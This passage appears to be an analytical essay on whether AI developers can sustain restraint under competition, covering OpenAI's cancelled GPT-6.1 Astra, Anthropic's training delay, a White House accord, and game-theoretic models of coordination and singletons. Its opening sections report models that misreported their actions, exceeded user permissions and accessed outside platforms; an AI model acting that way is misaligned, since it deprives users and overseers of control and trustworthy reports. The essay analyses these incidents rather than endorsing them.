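OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was supposed to be much better at completing tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, however, it did worse than expected on honesty about what it had done and on staying within the permission users had given it. News of the cancellation came on September 28. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

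Competitors went ahead with their own releases. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day (Lü, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, 2026), and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, Google released two more Gemini models, and China's Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, all before OpenAI had a replacement ready.

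OpenAI released that replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation became public and 75 days after the original Astra came out. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

The episode shows that a company can hold back a product while several rivals launch theirs. This is evidence against the strongest version of the competition view, in which any rival's release forces a company to respond at once. But OpenAI still had the original Astra to sell and, by its own account, caught up within two months. The decision would have been much harder for a company that expected to lose the whole market if it delayed by a few weeks.

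### A precautionary delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the changes as "costly delays" and said the six-week delay to training was a precaution, not a response to an incident.

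Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also moved sensitive training to isolated computers, to make model weights harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds, citing the essay, that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

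Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. If a new model arrived every three months and did most of the research, that wait would take up about 15% of each cycle. As with Shulman's probes, a company that pauses once loses little, but one that pauses in every generation can fall steadily behind.

Of the 2026 episodes, this one fits the competition view least well. The delay came after OpenAI and Google had both released flagship models in November. Bloomberg notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had reported security incidents in which test versions of its models accessed outside platforms, but Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so written commitments may be a poor guide to what a developer will do.

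Anthropic's circumstances made the delay easier to bear, however. It had released its own new flagship on November 9, so it had a recent product to sell, and it had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on November 19. Its market value soon fell from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, but AI shares were falling generally, so the drop does not measure what investors thought of the delay.

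Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. Drawing on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, the article describes a debate inside both companies about keeping some future models private or stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt.

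### Appeals to slow down together

In an essay in September, Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's leaders agreed that pacing development would make sense. Later that month, 22 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in a paper that AI systems might speed up the research that produces their successors. They asked for more openness about automated research and for stronger ways to intervene. In November, Pachocki argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them, though OpenAI did not commit to one.

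In his November essay, Amodei went further and asked for a federal law, because he thought voluntary measures would not bind everyone. He wanted companies to assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent experts would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence.

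These appeals fit the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues describe, in which no company will slow down alone. But a company that doubts Congress will act also gives up little by asking it to, and one that expects a law may hope that the rules will be harder on smaller competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has warned that companies might use safety concerns to win regulations that protect them from competition. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump's administration repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favour of what he called "tremendous self-policing".

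On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company will monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

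None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". In early December it was too soon to say whether the companies had kept it. At a December 3 meeting, they agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and said they would aim to have board committees review compliance by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors might make it harder for a company to hide careless work, but a company that waited out of caution would still have no assurance that its rivals would wait too.

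### Why did they hold back?

Competition, fear of legal trouble, public pressure and sincere caution could each explain some restraint by AI developers. A developer would have different reasons to start and end a pause depending on which of these motivated it.

| Main motive | When a pause should begin | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | When it costs little or protects the company's own position | When a rival gets close |
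| Legal exposure | After the company's systems have harmed outsiders | When the company can show that it has fixed the fault |
| Public pressure | When many people are paying attention | When their attention moves on |
| Sincere caution | When there are warning signs, even if nothing has gone wrong | When the danger is under control, whatever rivals are doing |

Fear of legal liability would explain OpenAI's two pauses well. Both followed incidents in which its systems had got past their restrictions, and the company later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and a government task force is considering how existing liability laws might apply to them. These risks fall mainly on the company whose system caused the harm, as does the private liability that raises the threshold for deployment in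 Tan's model. If fear of lawsuits caused the pauses, they would still be evidence that restraint can survive competition, but only where companies face legal liability.

The pauses are also consistent with caution, since OpenAI resumed work after saying that it had repaired the weaknesses. It never cited an approaching rival as a reason to restart, although any company would be reluctant to admit that. It also did not invoke its competitor clause when it explained the August pause or Astra's release.

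OpenAI may also have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for a more ordinary reason: it decided the product wasn't good enough. Businesses buy agents to act on their behalf, and few want one that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. In that case, competition for customers favoured restraint, as it might favour the agent that asks before deleting files.

Caution explains Anthropic's delay better than it explains OpenAI's pauses, if Amodei is right that no incident caused the delay. But Anthropic's own earlier incidents may have left it with similar legal worries and public scrutiny. A company asking for a law to slow everyone down is also more convincing if it has slowed down itself, and that credibility might be worth a six-week delay whether the company wants the law for safety or commercial advantage. Employees can sincerely favor caution while their company has other reasons to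 delay, so the motives are hard to separate even in principle.

A much longer halt by some company would have made the two views easier to distinguish. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a six-month halt by one company acting alone had a 20% chance of occurring in 2026 if caution often outweighs competition, and a 2% chance if it doesn't (the competition view). Someone who initially gave the two views equal odds and saw no such halt should now put the competition view at about 55%. Seeing one would have lowered it to 9%. The absence of a long halt is therefore only weak evidence for the competition view, because such halts would be rare on either view.

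The available cases may also be misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic lead partly because they have not held back enough to fall behind, so looking only at leading developers misses companies that fell behind because they held back. A company that decides not to build or release something may also never tell anyone. These two omissions could bias the evidence in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

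Some restraint also costs nothing. All eight models in TecAdmin's list of November releases, including Alibaba's, were available only through their developers' services, without downloadable weights. Keeping weights private preserves options, but it also lets the developer charge for every use. It would be stronger evidence of restraint if developers kept their weights private when publishing them was the only way to keep their customers.

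Anthropic's delay may become a better test in January. If the company is still dissatisfied with its security then, it will have to either extend the delay, as it has said it would, and let its competitors move further ahead, or start training a new model anyway.

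## What would make restraint stable?

The AI accord of September 2026 has no formal means of enforcement, so a company that waits has to hope its rivals will find it worthwhile to wait too. They may if they expect to keep dealing with one another and can retaliate against anyone who stops waiting. This kind of restraint can work without a central authority, but only if the rivals care enough about the future and none can win outright before the others respond.

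### Rivals who will meet again

Suppose two rivals choose between restraint and defection in every round. Each receives r if both hold back and p if both defect, while a rival that defects alone receives d. They start by holding back, but if either defects, both defect in every later round and receive p as the punishment.

A rival that breaks this pattern gains d − r at once and loses r − p in every round afterwards. If δ is the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one, it does at least as well by holding back when

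δ ≥ (d − r) / (d − p)

With r = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The weight on the next round, δ, depends on patience and on the chance of another round. A rival that discounts each round by 10% and sees a 30% chance that the game will end has δ = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is just enough.

The formula assumes that each rival sees a defection immediately. If cheating stays hidden for m rounds, the condition in this example becomes δᵐ ≥ 0.5. A rival with a δ of 0.9 would hold back if it expected to hide its cheating for six rounds, but not for seven. Restraint would be especially hard to sustain in space colonisation, because neighbours might not notice a secret launch for thousands of years.

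Another drawback of endless punishment is that a single misread signal ends restraint for good. Rivals could instead punish for two rounds and then resume restraint, which would let them recover from small disturbances but raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.62. Even above the threshold, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so rivals who start out distrusting each other may never reach the equilibrium with restraint.

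None of this works if one defection decides the contest, because no later round remains for punishment. The defector compares only a payoff of 5 with a payoff of 3. In less extreme cases, a defection has some chance q of being decisive, after which the winner keeps receiving 5 in every round. The condition for stable restraint is then δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5.

| Chance that a defection is decisive | Weight on the next round needed for restraint |
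|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1 |
| More than 50% | No weight is enough |

If victory brought 10 in every later round instead of 5, no weight on future rounds would be enough to sustain restraint once the chance of victory passed 22%. Patience doesn't help here, because a patient rival also cares more about winning permanently.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how the United States and China might restrain each other during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Restraint would require that each country can observe the other's resources and capabilities, that both are patient, and that no single defection is decisive. They could try to meet the last requirement by growing in proportion to each other and retaliating against small breaches before they became large.

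Rivals might also choose to stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that neither side could attack without fear of retaliation. By the same logic, Forethought suggests, each side might keep some way of disabling the other's AI capabilities by sacrificing its own. But it warns that a country could perhaps build up the decisive technology in secret, which would make the balance too fragile to rely on.

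### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which might be enough to prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. With strong multilateral coordination, states or other actors could ban them by agreement. If defense had a strong advantage over offense, each actor could ignore its competitors without losing what it has.

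If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented figures of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the lower bound is 0.21. Assadi gives no estimates, but he argues that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence. For example, the bound would be below 1% for someone who is 80% sure that each condition in turn fails, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The formula also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. A 10% chance that it doesn't would lower the bound from 0.21 to about 0.19.

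The second and third probabilities are conditional. A world government may fail to form because conquest is too difficult, so its absence is some evidence that defence is strong. Someone who estimated the three probabilities separately might therefore set the third too high.

The list is probably also incomplete. Competition might produce an outcome that most people would have chosen anyway, which wouldn't be an evolutionary future by Assadi's definition. An audience member at Carlsmith's 2025 talk raised this possibility, pointing out that firms in a market compete to satisfy people's preferences. Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them, so a market full of unconscious agents might trade efficiently in staples and paper clips. But he doesn't think a world shaped by unlimited competition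 would necessarily be worthless, since, for example, consciousness may come with any mind intelligent enough to model itself.

Selection may also have too little time to change colonists' values much if they reach every available galaxy in two or three hops, even with no government, no agreement and weak defences. To allow for such possibilities, the bound should be multiplied by the chance that unchecked competition goes far enough in an unwanted direction. If that chance is 80%, the bound falls from 0.21 to about 0.17.

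Other considerations raise the probability. Assadi stresses that his conditions make it possible to choose the future but don't guarantee it. A world government might never use its power to restrain competition, or it might collapse. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each century, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Even a million years would be a tiny part of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. So 0.21 is better read as a rough guide than as a strict minimum.

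### When holding is cheaper than taking

A defensive advantage is the only one of the three conditions that doesn't require rivals to agree or submit to anybody. If an actor spent 1% of its wealth on defences, and an attacker had to spend 1,000 times as much to overcome them, the attack would cost ten times the most it could win. A much richer rival could afford that but would lose wealth by it, so it would attack only if it wanted the defender gone for some other reason.

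Assadi's historical example is the hunter-gatherers of remote islands. Farmers displaced foragers across the major continents, but they couldn't reach places such as the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean until ocean navigation improved. The islanders could keep foraging no matter how productive farming was elsewhere. But distance protected them only until ships could reach them, and they couldn't control when that happened.

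In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. But this won't protect anyone from rivals inside the same group, and by then the first colonists will have claimed whatever they could reach.

Before that, the stability of restraint depends on whether fighting in space favours the defender. The informal estimate of 80% came from a commenter on Carlsmith's talk. Carlsmith himself said he was no expert on the physics, and sounded surprised at how confident other people were. The commenter's main reason was that sending things a long way quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can devote a small fraction of its own to defence and be fairly safe from anyone who doesn't commit far more.

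The commenter also warned that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge quickly enough, so a safe defender might have to use its resources less efficiently. The same commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that advanced actors could cause vacuum decay, a separate danger. If the two questions are independent, the chance that defenders are safe from both conquest and vacuum decay is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Neither estimate comes from a published analysis, so they show little more than what one informed person believed.

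Strong defences also protect only what somebody already holds. Where territory is unclaimed, they make haste more attractive, because whoever takes it first can keep it. A civilisation could safely spend a million years deciding what to do with a galaxy it owned, but if it took that long to decide whether to settle others, it might find them all taken. Assadi notes that actors may also have to give up consumption now to reach the safe period at all, and it is uncertain whether they would.

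### Can an AI developer hold its ground?

The law protects an AI developer's buildings and money from rivals, but the developer's influence is harder to protect. Its influence depends largely on having models that customers prefer, so a developer that stops improving its models loses customers to rivals that keep improving theirs. Model weights are also easier to steal than to guard, because a thief needs to succeed only once.

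A developer can delay for a while. OpenAI withdrew a finished model in 2026 and, by its own account, caught up within two months. Large cash reserves and loyal business customers might support a longer delay, but both would run down as the developer waited, whereas a defensive advantage would let it wait indefinitely. And no security measure can stop a rival from building the system that the developer wanted the world to wait for.

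Countries are better placed. Assadi points out that North Korea has about one-twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than one-twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. A country with a reliable deterrent might be able to stay out of an AI race and still be safe from invasion.

That safety would last only as long as the deterrent worked. Assadi says that if one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others didn't, it might be able to conquer the world. The shield would be defensive, but its owner could attack without fear of retaliation. Stability therefore depends on whether defence is cheap for everyone. A country that expects AI to give its rival a shield has a reason to race even if it doesn't want to attack.

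### What the fishers of Alanya had

Many groups have managed a shared resource without a ruler or private owners. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such cases, and Assadi describes her example of a fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, the fishers there agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone eventually had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

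The repeated-game condition helps explain why this could work. A fisher who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user the same morning, so cheating was hard to hide. Nobody could win the whole fishery by cheating once, and a day's catch from a stolen spot was worth little compared with years of fishing among the same neighbours.

Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have maintained similar arrangements for common land for centuries. States have also coordinated, for example to limit the use of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi rightly takes these cases as evidence that coordination doesn't always need a central power. But AI developers work in private, change their methods every few months, and may be in a contest that a single success would decide. An AI agreement would have to create the conditions that the fishers already had.

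### Why rivals fail to agree

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides could have kept. Assadi uses two of Fearon's answers, private information and the difficulty of making binding commitments, to explain why rivals might fail to agree on restraint.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think country A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 50 from war and B expects 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. Now suppose A thinks its chance is 80% because of a secret weapon, while B thinks A's chance is only 50%. A won't accept less than 70, and B won't give up more than 60. They could avoid the war if A revealed the weapon, but revealing it might let B prepare a defence.

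AI might make such secrets less of an obstacle. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If they could work here, a developer might prove that a training run had stayed below an agreed size while keeping the model secret. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could let leaders show how determined they are. AI assistants could also help negotiators see consequences they would otherwise miss. Assadi suggests that the First World War might have been avoided if the German, Russian and Austrian leaders had realised how large a war they were starting.

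Yet AI could also make deception easier. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write dishonest software for checking nuclear disarmament. The program was supposed to compare an object with a known warhead and report only whether they matched. The winning code looked harmless, but it changed how much of the data the program analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A country using it could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. More capable AI might write better tricks like this as well as find them, and it is unclear whether cheats or inspectors would gain more.

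The other obstacle, which remains even if both countries know everything, is that nobody can hold A to a promise. Suppose they agree to give A 60 of the disputed 100, and holding that territory raises A's chance of winning a later war to 80%. B would then expect only 10 from fighting, so A could demand far more than before, even if it had promised to make no further demands. If B foresees this, it may prefer to fight immediately, while it can still expect 30.

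Escrow might help make restraint stable. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they break its terms, much like the collateral Tan proposes for AI developers. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement on their own. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code and altering themselves so that they can't break a promise. Assadi doubts this because, if those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as transparent to them as our brains are to us.

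AI could make commitments harder to keep by quickly changing the balance of power. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. If the country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor that Britain did, it would reach about 75%. Either gain would be large enough to tempt the country to break old promises, and few deposits could outweigh it.

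Rivals would agree more easily if they wanted more similar things. Assadi suggests that some disputes about values may really be disputes about facts, which better evidence could settle, and that people might reach similar moral conclusions after enough thought. Growing wealth might also help, because people who already have plenty value further gains less. All three are uncertain, and the first two take time. They give rivals who disagree another reason to delay irreversible steps, but they don't help rivals who can't yet agree to delay.

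### The case for a singleton

Bostrom's case for a singleton starts from two ways to change the course of evolution, one of which is to stop dangerous types from ever arising. Even perfect copying wouldn't achieve this, and preventing them all might require a static society that banned experimentation, which he thinks would be undesirable in itself.

The other way is to change which kinds of mind succeed. A government could tax the hollowed-out minds of his outsourcing scenario and subsidise conscious ones that still enjoy their lives. It would only have to make sure that the conscious minds kept enough resources to flourish. It could let the more efficient types survive, and they might do useful work and increase everyone's wealth.

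A country that paid these subsidies alone would become less productive than its neighbours and fall behind. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals, and those that paid the subsidies would shrink or change their policy. Bostrom therefore thinks the policy could last only under a singleton, which would have no competitors.

This conclusion is stronger than Assadi's, but some of the difference is terminology. A singleton in Bostrom's sense can be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an extremely powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that people everywhere enforce. An alliance that reliably restrained its members would therefore be multilateral coordination to Assadi and a singleton to Bostrom. They do disagree about defence. If a generous country's neighbours couldn't profitably attack it, it could keep its policy while its share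 of the world shrank.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could leave daily life mostly alone, permit experiments, and intervene only if something threatened its constitution. It could also postpone colonising space until it knew how to keep distant colonists loyal. Each probe would have a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law requiring it to give the same desire to any copies it made. He argues that the probability of a defection could approach zero if safety standards kept rising as technology improved. That would fix the enforcement problem in Hanson's model, where a government loses control of the frontier, but only if the technology existed before anyone left.

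A singleton could appear without anyone setting out to create one. International bodies today mostly rely on weak incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds them trying to build weapons. Assadi says that if such bodies gained the power to enforce their decisions directly, they would become a world government. He also reports Hanson's view that national elites might gradually merge into a global elite that rules in much the same way.

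### Would the cure close options too?

A singleton strong enough to prevent irreversible steps could itself be irreversible. Bostrom says that a stable singleton would have to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution. People who later decided that the constitution was a mistake might then be unable to replace it. Bostrom also warns that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

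The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, explains why a worldwide tyranny could last longer than any past one. Its subjects and rulers would have no other country to compare it with. It could also avoid all change, which is a simple way to stay in power, without falling behind anyone. Rivals may overtake a dictatorship that does this today.

Hanson objects that even a well-meaning central authority might decay. As Assadi summarises his argument, living things age, and physical objects, software, legal systems and firms also seem to "rot". When a firm declines, competitors replace it. A world government would have no competitors to replace it, so its performance could get steadily worse.

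The same worry applies to a long period of reflection, in which humanity would put off irreversible decisions until it had thought carefully about its values. Some institution would have to restrain people who didn't want to wait. If reflection lasted for centuries, the institution would need to stay competent and honest all that time without competition. It would also have a say in when the reflection ended, and its members would lose power by ending it. A fixed end date would reduce this danger, but nobody can know in advance how long the thinking will take.

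Carlsmith is torn between the two dangers. Restraining locust values might involve banning people from creating agents that have them, or enforcing limits on population growth, technology, weapons and the settlement of space. These measures frighten him. He says people who favour more control tend to picture their ideal version of it and may get something much worse, such as totalitarian rule or an incompetent monopoly. Even so, he concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values.

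If a permanent tyranny and an evolutionary future are equally bad, and a singleton would cut the chance of the latter from 21% to zero, then creating one is a mistake if it brings more than a 21% chance of permanent tyranny. Nobody has reliable figures for either probability. But a narrow agreement that forbids a few dangerous steps seems likely to carry less risk of tyranny than a government with power over everything, even if it prevents less. Assadi likewise thinks that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government. He also cautions that deliberate action may not solve the problem at all, because the more competition shapes history, the less anyone's decisions can change it.

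A singleton might still meet competitors from elsewhere. When a questioner asked whether a civilisation that had restrained itself would lose to aliens that hadn't, Carlsmith agreed that it would either lose or end up in wasteful arms races. He guessed that life is so rare that we may never meet aliens. If he is wrong, a singleton would have to keep up with rivals it had never seen, which weakens its reason for restraint.

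### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Option preservation normally favours waiting until more is known, but Forethought points out that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows the outcome. A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Likewise, rivals who wait to find out which of them will dominate may lose the chance to share power.

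In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about proportional gains, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would give both countries fifty times that amount.

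The same assumption shows how an agreement becomes harder as the outcome gets clearer.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Would an equal split suit both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | No |

At 95%, the two could still agree on an unequal split, but China's bargaining position would be very weak. Once the winner was certain, it would have no reason to share.

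The result depends heavily on how much each country wants to avoid the worst outcome. A country that cared equally about every unit would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and very slightly prefer it to a certain 5,000, as presumably would locusts. The case for an early agreement is therefore strongest when the rivals are cautious about losing and have no use for most of the universe.

The agreement would also have to survive after one side pulled ahead, the same difficulty that makes Tan's prize-sharing hard to enforce. Forethought suggests several remedies besides balanced growth. Each country could hand some decisions to AI systems that would punish violations in proportion to the breach, even if its leaders no longer wanted to. The two could build a joint force controlled by AI systems bound to the agreement. They could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European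 Union did partly to make war among themselves less thinkable. In each case they would need to check that the systems did what their builders claimed, and leaders may not trust untested machines with so much. Forethought is unsure whether such an agreement is possible but says it is more hopeful than not.

An agreement with a shorter term would require less trust. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. The United States and China could similarly divide only the resources they expected to use within 20 years. But each would want to be as strong as possible when the term ended, so the agreement might collapse into a race shortly before then.

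Forethought would also allow some private agreements. For example, someone who values wealth mainly if objective moral truths exist could agree to pay another person if careful AI research concludes there are none, and to be paid if it concludes there are. But people might commit themselves before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation, sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

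To limit such mistakes, Forethought suggests testing whether people understand an agreement, letting courts or AI arbitrators cancel agreements that were clearly unwise from the start, and capping the share of their future claim that people can commit. With a cap of 10%, a person who made the worst possible bargain would still have 90% of their claim. Early agreements could also settle who owns resources but leave open what the owners do with them.

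These safeguards are easier to apply to citizens than to great powers. No court could cancel an unwise treaty between the United States and China, and a 10% cap would leave most of the resources to fight over. Forethought defends early agreements partly by arguing that everyone involved expects to benefit and nobody else is worse off. The second claim is doubtful when two governments divide nearly all future resources between them, because most of the world's people live in neither country and might have hoped for a share.
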